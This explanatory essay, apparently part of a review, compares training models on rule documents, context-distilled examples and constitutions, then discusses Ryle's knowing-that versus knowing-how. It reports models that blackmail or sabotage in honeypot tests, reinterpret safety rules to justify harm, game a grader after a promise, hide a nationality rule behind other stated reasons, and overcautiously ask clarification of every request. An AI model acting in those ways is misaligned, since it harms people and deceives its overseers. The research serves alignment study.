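Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, training on documents and then conversations matched training on conversations alone, with about 40 times fewer conversations. On Qwen3, the same result took about 60 times fewer conversations when they had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios leave out the cost of the documents, though machine-written documents are cheap.

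The advantage of the documents can disappear when examples are plentiful. With the most examples, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved under either method, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The test could not show a difference at that point, so the documents might still help on a harder test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little for a developer who does a lot of reasoning training. They ran this comparison only once per condition.

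### Rules with and without reasons

A spec can state bare rules or explain them. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated each rule and what it required. The second added the values behind each rule, and the third instead added more detailed subrules to match the second's length. They used the same amount of training text for each version.

The specs with subrules and with reasons both reduced misbehavior compared with the bare rules, so part of the benefit may come from detail of any kind. Reasons were especially effective against "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

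Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules made little difference to how models scored on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability. They trained a separate copy of gpt-oss-20b on each of three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from a rule about being pro-American.

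The quality of the reasons may explain the conflict. In the third constitution, the model's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is a much weaker guide to unfamiliar cases than an explanation of why harm is bad. The models were also trained extensively to follow their constitutions, including with reinforcement learning, and later training rewarded them for breaking the rules. Reasons may matter most when a model has few examples and has to infer what to do in other cases.

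### Writing examples with the rule in the prompt

All of these methods need conversations in which an assistant follows the rule, and writing tens of thousands by hand is slow. Models follow a rule better when it is in their context, so developers usually generate the conversations with the rule in the prompt. For Pangolin, a developer would put "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" in the prompt, ask about the weather, and record the German reply, then delete the sentence and train the model on the question and reply. This method is called context distillation, and deliberative alignment also uses it.

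*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method and explains why training on a text differs from having it in the context. If a model reads the numbers from 1 to 63, it expects 64 next. If it is instead finetuned on that list, it doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text, though it will recognize the counting pattern when it sees one. Finetuning changes what the model thinks texts in general look like, whereas a prompt tells it what has come before. Context distillation trains for the second effect directly, by minimizing

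loss = *D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*(*X*))

Here *C* is the text in the prompt, *X* is what follows, *p*₀ is the original model and *p* is the model being trained. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained model without *C* gives every continuation the same probability as the original model with *C*.

The 2021 experiments used a prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, but not all. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

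Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to task instructions. On ten tasks, a model with the instructions in its prompt scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Without them it scored 9.0, because it had no description of the task. After distillation it scored 34.7 without instructions, so it kept about three quarters of the gain from having them in the prompt.

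In the terms used for Pangolin, the method brings unprompted use closer to in-context use without relying on recall, because the model never has to predict the rule itself. How well the model uses a rule in context also limits what the method can teach. When Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of right and wrong answers, performance on a task generally improved more if the explanations had already helped in the prompt.

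Another of their experiments shows how distilled examples can leave the rule's condition unclear. They trained a model to perform several tasks, each with its own index number, then reassigned the numbers. When each number appeared only with its own kind of input, the model scored 68% on the tasks with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. It had learned to recognize the input and mostly ignored the number. After training on inputs mixed across the tasks, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. Similarly, a model that learns to answer weather questions in German might do so whether or not it is supposed to be Pangolin.

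In a newer version, the model being trained writes the replies. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the model answer without the rule, then adjusts its word probabilities toward those of a teacher model that has the rule in its context. This corrects the model on replies it would actually give. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher is the original model with a constitution in its system prompt, and the student is the same model with a small set of added weights and no system prompt.

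Descriptions can also come after the examples. *Open Character Training* (2025) first distills a constitution into a model, then asks the model for texts such as a long biography of itself covering its beliefs and values. It then trains the model on those texts to add details of character that the constitution leaves out.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues used context distillation to find out what makes an example of good conduct effective. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs.

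The researchers first used Claude to generate thousands of scenarios much like the test, then finetuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Misbehavior fell only to 15%.

The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the transcripts and removed them before training. The best instructions were to consider the role of AI agents carefully, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The assistant made the same choice as before but discussed its values and obligations more often in its replies. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The result was similar when the researchers compared datasets of equal size.

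The most effective dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It contained no honeypots. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests faster ways to get approval. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on the conversations also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behavior.

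That audit matters because training on near-copies of a test can raise a model's score without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Their follow-up suggests more specifically that conversations about ethical dilemmas do very little unless the answers are good. To produce the advice, Claude drafts a question, improves it, answers it with instructions in the prompt, and then rewrites the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the improvement of the question made little difference, but skipping the final rewrite left misbehavior at 19%, hardly better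 than with no added training.

The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either, because the researchers also added instructions to be open and to respect human decisions. It shows that a model can learn very different amounts from two sets of examples that demonstrate the same action. The "reasons" in these experiments are explanations to the user, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning stage.

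### Documents and chats for Gemini

Google DeepMind also followed its documents about Gemini 3 Flash's good traits with conversations in which an assistant showed those traits. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the assistant's replies with a trait in its system prompt, and the team removed that prompt before training.

Training on documents improved the model's ability to list the traits much more than training on conversations did. Conversations improved behavior on all four safety tests, which included a therapy client with growing delusions and an auditor who applied pressure over five turns. Documents helped on most of these tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. The earliest document-trained versions could list traits without reliably showing them, so conversations were the more dependable way to change behavior.

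Training on documents was also harder to get right. It often damaged the model's general abilities in the weeks before it produced any benefit. The team thinks it helped to start from a model without chat training, because the documents then had no chat skills to erase. Such damage can look like good behavior, because a model that has forgotten how to call tools won't use them to do harm, and it may invent a principled excuse for not trying.

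The model could also learn a trait without its condition. The team wrote many examples of the form "if X then Y", where X is a situation that calls for trait Y. When nearly every training text contains both X and Y, a model can predict the texts just as well by learning "always do Y". For instance, when the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began to do so for every request, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but too few showed the assistant simply answering a clear request.

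The documents had a similar flaw when the team generated them from a short list of traits, because each one forced a trait into the story. A description should be able to prevent this, since it can state in a sentence when a trait applies. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team didn't test that change separately, so they have only an impression that it helped. Mixing ordinary chat data in with the conversations also helped, presumably because it showed the model many requests that call for none of the traits.

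To find unwanted patterns before training, the team had a model search batches of data for recurring features and count them. Two common ones were opening with a verdict on the user's claim and opening with sympathy for the user's feelings. Removing the examples that opened with a verdict reduced such openings in the trained model's replies from 52% to 41%. Removing those that opened with sympathy reduced sympathetic openings from 26% to 20%. Neither change affected how often the model endorsed a client's delusions, so a model can pick up habits from its examples that a safety test doesn't reveal.

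### How easily examples outweigh documents

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few examples contradict the documents. GLM-4.5-Air had read 190 million tokens about the charter and followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model still answered questions about the charter as well as before and said that it preferred following rules to making a profit.

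A few clear examples can also have much of the same effect as the documents. After reading only unrelated text instead of the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 77% of the time when 2% of its examples showed the assistant choosing the charter's crew over a cheaper one. With Gemma 3 27B, the same change raised the rate to 85%, compared with 75% for documents followed by ambiguous examples. A developer who can identify a situation where two rules lead to different choices may therefore get better results from writing 164 examples of it than from millions of tokens of explanation.

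The documents offered more, but not complete, protection in the office scenario. In Baines and colleagues' own version of that experiment, Qwen2.5's misbehavior rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, compared with 65% without documents. Qwen3 was less sensitive to contradictory examples.

Developers can't demonstrate every rule, so documents should be most valuable for the rules that no example covers. The crew-assignment charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, and the examples demonstrated only five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time without charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents.

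Training a model on examples of some rules can make it follow other rules less often. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about its rules, then on programs that used only four of them. The largest model followed four other rules, such as writing AND and OR in capitals, on 75% of test problems before training on the programs and 50% afterwards. The programs neither used nor broke those rules, and the model may have learned that Python 4 code doesn't use them.

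OpenAI found that documents had little effect on agent tests, but its models weren't then trained on examples of good conduct, so the finding isn't evidence against training on documents and then on examples. It is harder to tell how much description contributes, because documents can contain examples too. About half of Baines and colleagues' charter documents work through a case and name the crew that should get the job. The full set of documents raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of following the charter from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced every worked case with the same amount of descriptive text, the rate rose only to 37%. Description alone produced about a third of the gain, and the examples inside the documents appear to account for most of the rest.

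## Knowing that and knowing how: how far the comparison with people holds

Philosophers and psychologists studied the gap between stating a rule and following it long before language models existed. Many of them distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. In these terms, GPT-3 knew that Pangolin answers in German but didn't know how to answer as Pangolin. The comparison is natural, but only part of the human theory behind it, which covers memory, practice and motivation, applies to a neural network.

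### Ryle's chess player

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its modern form. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play badly. He is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. If he does, he may not see that it suits the position, or he may see that it does but not know how to apply it.

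Pangolin's English reply has nearly the same possible causes: the model may not retrieve the rule, may not treat it as applying, or may not carry it out. The comparison is weakest for the second cause. The chess player has to judge whether a maxim suits the position, but he never doubts that the advice is meant for him, whereas a model may have to infer whether a sentence about Pangolin applies to it.

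Ryle argues against the view, which he calls intellectualist, that people act intelligently only by first considering some truth about how to act. He objects that people can also consider truths well or badly, for example by picking the wrong maxim. On the intellectualist view, doing this well would require considering another truth first, and so on without end, which means nobody could begin to act intelligently.

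He takes another version of the argument from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this, recites it along with the premises, and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More statements of the same kind won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference.

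The same regress applies to models that write out a rule before acting on it. Such a model also has to follow a second rule, roughly "consult the policy when a request looks risky". If it could follow that rule only by writing it out first, it would need a third rule to tell it when to do so, and so on. At some point the model has to act correctly without reciting a rule first. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the habit of consulting the policy from training examples.

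### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defend the view Ryle attacked, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains the position, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way you yourself could swim. Part of the evidence is linguistic. "Mary knows how to swim" resembles "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", which is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one.

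Defenders of this view stop the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact to use it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using her knowledge of how the door opens without needing to say anything to herself about it.

In a harder objection, a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her and so knows the relevant fact, but would still drown if thrown into the pool. Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil has to grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching a swimmer doesn't give him. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces knowing how under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

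The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion of a practical representation more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already perform. This suggests that a description should work better when it relies on skills the model already has, which fits Turpin's finding that descriptions of less standard tasks mostly failed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models of GPT-3's family could write German, and GPT-3 still never wrote it in the one-hop Pangolin test.

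The outcome of this debate matters little for the study of models, because both sides accept that someone can state a fact about how to do something and still be unable to do it. They disagree about whether what that person lacks is also knowledge of a fact.

### Skill without memory

Psychologists have their own reasons for separating the two kinds of knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from a patient called HM, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Surgeons removed parts of his brain, including the hippocampus, to relieve his severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. Since he couldn't have stored any new facts about the task, many researchers concluded that skills belong to a separate "procedural" system and facts to a "declarative"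 one.

Defenders of intellectualism point out that HM needed the instructions again at the start of every trial and couldn't deliberately begin the task without them. His performance may therefore have depended on both the skill he retained and the knowledge of the task that someone had to give him each time.

The psychologist John Anderson, who drew on Ryle's distinction, proposed in 1983 that practice turns knowing that into knowing how. A learner driver begins with facts, such as the order in which to use the pedals, and has to recall and interpret them one by one. Practice compiles these facts into procedures of the form "in this situation, with this goal, do that", which the driver can carry out without recalling the facts. This would also explain why experts often find it hard to say what they are doing.

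### The general and the tumor

The closest human parallel to the Pangolin experiments comes from research on problem solving, not motor skills. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

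Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups, which approach along different roads and arrive together. These are the shares of students who found the matching solution, in full or in part, in two of the experiments:

| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
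|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story to reread, and a hint that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorized among two others, and a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorized among two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |

The two groups that memorized the story recalled similar amounts of it, about 32 and 34 of its 43 points. Of the 15 students without a hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. Two of the three who succeeded gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered the stories, so perhaps only one student connected the story to the problem.

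These groups are small, but other results show the same pattern. In another experiment with 37 students and no distracting stories, 43% found the solution before a hint, and the total rose to 76% after it. Pedone et al. (2001) summarize the verbal studies by saying that roughly 10% of people solve the problem without a story, 30% solve it with the story alone, and about another 50% solve it after a hint.

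The hint told the students only that something they had read might be useful, without saying which story to use or how it applied. It therefore tests retrieval more cleanly than the usual in-context test for models, which puts the whole rule in the prompt and so supplies both the cue and the content. The equivalent for Pangolin would be to add "something you have learned about this chatbot may matter here" to the weather question. If the model then replied in German, its earlier failure would very likely have been one of retrieval. Jang and colleagues' experiment on capitals comes close to this test, because changing the end of a request gave the model a cue but no information about the answer.

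The model's failure is in one respect stranger than the students'. The students had to see that soldiers correspond to rays, and Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people make such connections much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different. The weather prompt required no analogy, and it contained Pangolin's name.

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, gave a version of the test to 199 students and GPT-4. Everyone read two stories. One described the converging rays, and the other explained that shipwrecked sailors believed dolphins save people because those pushed out to sea never came back to say otherwise. Each participant then tried to solve one of two business problems, first without a hint and then with one. One problem was how to supply a factory when neither road nor rail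 could carry everything, and the other was why a voluntary training program had succeeded in a trial but failed when it became compulsory.

On the factory problem, GPT-4 used the analogy in one of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one. The students improved only from 6.3% to 8.7%. On the training problem, GPT-4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs without a hint, but it did not report using the dolphin story in any of them. It had probably already learned about this kind of bias.

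However, the hint also led GPT-4 to credit the wrong story. It claimed to have used the story about rays in 14 of 15 runs on the training problem, and the dolphin story in all 15 runs on the factory problem. The students credited the wrong story in only 6 of 46 cases for each story. GPT-4 is an old model, and it had both stories in its prompt, so the result isn't evidence about facts stored in weights. But it is a reason to also test any hint on chatbots to which the rule doesn't apply. A model that takes a hint as an instruction to use whatever it has read may start answering in German for every chatbot.

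*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses these studies to argue that people, too, are bad at the kind of transfer that critics demand of AI. It also cites an experiment in which college students learned a procedure from a problem about arranging plants in a garden. Surprisingly few could apply it to a new problem, even when they were told which numbers corresponded. A hint helps people who haven't noticed a connection, but not those who can't work out how to adapt the old solution. Likewise, a hint can't make a model succeed more often than it does with the rule in full view.

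### If-then plans

People also fail to act on rules they have set for themselves. Prestwich et al. (2015) report a review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in behavior. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's remedy is a plan that names a situation and an action, such as "If I order lunch at the café, then I will choose the vegetable side." Gollwitzer (2013), in *Implementation intentions*, attributes its effect to a strong association between the situation and the action, which makes the action more automatic. The situation brings the goal to mind, so the person doesn't have to remember it unprompted.

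Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, found an average effect of *d* = 0.65 in 94 tests, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analyzed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 on thoughts, feelings and behavior. The website The Behavioral Scientist gives the overall average as 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person with a plan does better than about 64% of people without one. The figure would be 74% with the older estimate and 50% with no effect.

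Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal. The benefit of the if-then form suggests that a description should tie the behavior to the situation that calls for it. Berglund and colleagues found something similar when they finetuned models on instructions. The instructions worked far better when the question came before the answer.

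The reason is probably different, though. Whether those models followed the rule depended on word order. A person who reads "Choose the vegetable side when you order lunch" can presumably act on it just as well as if lunch were mentioned first. The human research supports naming the cue, and the model results also support putting it first.

Models can also learn the action in an if-then rule without its condition, as Gemini did when it began to ask for clarification of every request, vague or not. Someone who plans to order vegetables at a café already knows how to behave elsewhere, but a model in training may be learning how to behave when the condition doesn't hold from the same examples that teach it the rule.

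### Acting without saying, and saying without being told

HM learned a skill but did not remember learning it. Something similar can happen in models. *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small chat model, to decide on loans after writing out its reasoning. The training rewarded the model for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. Afterwards it followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason.

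Instead, the model gave other reasons. Two applicants differed only in nationality, and both had expenses about $1,090 above their income. The model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. When the experimenters kept the written reasoning but swapped the nationality in the prompt, about 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so nationality influenced the decisions mostly through the reasoning.

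This is weaker than HM's case in one important way, because nobody asked the model directly which applicants it approves, and it might have answered correctly. It may also have avoided mentioning nationality because chat training discourages such reasons, although it rarely cited most of the more acceptable criteria, such as occupation, when those decided the outcome. Or the model may never have justified a loan by nationality, so the training had no such explanation to strengthen.

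Conversely, Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models finetuned on examples of a behavior, without any description of it, could then describe it. The risk-loving model that Evans mentions belongs to this line of work. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. In one, the model plays a game in which it must get the user to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or revealing its aim. When asked afterwards to name or define the word, the model gave answers that fitted the target 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Models trained to take risks described themselves correctly every time.

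Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the untrained models answered, and at least one question about the game reveals the word. But for risk-taking and insecure code, adding a direction learned from the other task produced correct self-descriptions in only about 10% to 22% of answers, which serves as a rough baseline. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides a different kind of support, reporting that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and changed their predictions when further training changed the behavior.

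Human experts often can't explain what they do, but that is a poor guide to whether a model trained only on examples can describe the rule it learned. Whether it does may depend partly on how it is asked. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their models directly, while in the loan experiment the model had to mention the rule unprompted.

### Two stores in one network

A language model could have separate stores for facts and skills even though it has a single set of weights. A brain is also a single network of cells, and the case for two systems in people rests on the finding that damage can impair one and spare the other.

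Many people who distinguish knowing that from knowing how in language models don't need the comparison with people to hold. *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis, uses "declarative" for recalling and using facts and "procedural" for performing tasks. The terms are harmless and often convenient as labels for two groups of abilities.

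The terms can still mislead. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, cite Ryle and test the two kinds of knowledge by adding hints to a model's prompt. Some hints list the facts needed for a question, and others give a step-by-step plan. The facts helped more on ten of the thirteen tests, while plans helped more on simple arithmetic. But a written plan is still a description, like a recipe, so the experiment compares two kinds of *knowing that*. In Ryle's own example, a good chef is one who cooks well, not one who can cite the recipes.

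The evidence for separate stores in the stronger sense is thin. GPT-3 could state a rule without following it, and the loan model followed a rule without stating it. This resembles the double pattern that psychologists look for, but the two results came from different training, and one store that responds to different cues could produce both. A better test would be to remove different parts of a single trained model. The case for two stores would be much stronger if removing one part eliminated recall of the rule but left the behavior intact, and removing another did the reverse.

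Bozoukov and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for general tendencies. They trained only a minimal adjustment to one part of one layer, using examples of risky choices, and the model then also described itself as risk-seeking. This didn't require changing a separate store of facts. However, the adjusted layer might feed two separate systems later in the model, so the results don't settle the question either.

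A model holds information in its weights and in its context, which differ as sharply as the two human memory systems are supposed to. HM's instructions were a little like a system prompt, in that somebody had to supply them again each time. Unlike a model, though, HM improved from one trial to the next.

### Practice

Unlike a person, a deployed model doesn't get better at following a rule by using it, so the comparison with people is misleading here. The model can answer ten thousand questions with a rule in its prompt and be no better at following the rule once it is removed, because the model's weights haven't changed. Earlier replies can serve as examples for later ones, but only within the same conversation.

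Context distillation is the closest counterpart in model training to Anderson's compilation through practice. It teaches a model to follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. Anderson's learner works from remembered facts, but a model trained this way never has to store the rule as a sentence.

Even when a model has stored a description, practicing part of it doesn't teach the model to follow the rest. Baines and colleagues' model followed the charter clauses it had practiced far more reliably than the two it had only read about.

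GPT-4o also faintly resembled the expert who can no longer state the steps. It eventually became less likely to call itself Axolotl as it practiced Axolotl's style, though this may have been ordinary forgetting.

Ryle separates two results of practice that Anderson's account treats as one. Drill produces blind habits, like a circus seal's, while training produces skills, which let people recognize and correct their own mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of answering "no" to true sums looks like the product of drill, as does Claude Sonnet 4.5's good conduct on the blackmail test, which carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. This distinction may be more useful to developers than the one between knowing that and knowing how, because it bears on which training examples they choose.

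### Whether reciting is knowing

Recall in a language model is a form of behavior, but calling it "knowing that" treats it as different in kind from behavior. One could say that GPT-3 learned one activity, describing Pangolin, but not another, speaking as Pangolin. Ryle similarly thinks that stating rules is just one more thing people can do well or badly.

His imaginary opponent answers that the stupid chess player never really knew the maxims and had only verbal habits, like those of a schoolboy who has learned the multiplication table by rote. Some model behavior fits this description, such as the reversal curse, where a model can state a fact in one order but not in the other.

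Rote learning doesn't explain everything, though. The Pangolin models could answer questions phrased in new ways, and LLaMA-7B found the reward for German reviews only if it had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin.

Ryle offers another test, which is whether someone can use a fact as well as recite it. If a man can recite the distances from Oxford to various towns but can't work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance. He has "museum-possession" of the fact but not "workshop-possession". Balesni and colleagues' models were in the same position when they could state who Russ's wife was and where she was born, but couldn't name her birthplace without writing out the steps.

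How flexibly a model can use a fact depends heavily on how it learned that fact. After reading thousands of varied documents, Slocum and colleagues' models used a false oven temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The comparison with people tends to hide this dependence, because it suggests that facts are flexible knowledge and skills are rigid. People are also less flexible than the comparison assumes, as we saw with the students who had just memorized the story of the general.

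We could instead ask what the model believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a definition on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. By this definition, recall alone is weak evidence of belief. But applying the definition requires some idea of what the model is trying to do. A reply in English counts against the model believing what it read about Pangolin when the prompt asks how Pangolin would respond, because the aim is then clear, but not when an assistant that has only read about Pangolin is replying as itself.

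A follower of Ryle also wouldn't conclude that the model knows the rule just because a probe detects "German" in its activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that his critics beg the question when they explain intelligent action by inner representations of propositions.

### Weak will

Ryle admits that he often persuades himself to smoke less while he is filling and lighting his pipe. He has the rule in mind, agrees with it and could easily follow it. People who see a model state a rule and then break it may suspect the same weakness of will.

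A person with a weak will judges that she ought to do one thing but does another because a competing desire is stronger. The Pangolin experiments show no sign of such a desire. A reply in English is the most likely continuation of an English question. The poor match between the values models state and the actions they choose isn't good evidence of a competing desire either.

The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise did have something to gain. But it worked out what it expected the grader to reward, made a plan and carried it out, which is closer to deliberate disobedience than to weak will. Pathmanathan and Huang's models fit better, because an old tendency to give unsafe answers had apparently won out over their new reasoning about safety, much as the pipe does. Even so, calling this weak will adds nothing testable unless researchers can measure the competing motive separately from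 the behavior it is supposed to explain.

The label matters because it affects the choice of remedy. If Pangolin's English reply came from weak will, the developer should make the model care more about following the rule. If the model never retrieved the rule, caring more would change nothing, but a cue or some examples might be enough. The o3 checkpoint had already written down what leadership wanted, so a reminder would have added nothing, and the remedy there would be to make the model care more.
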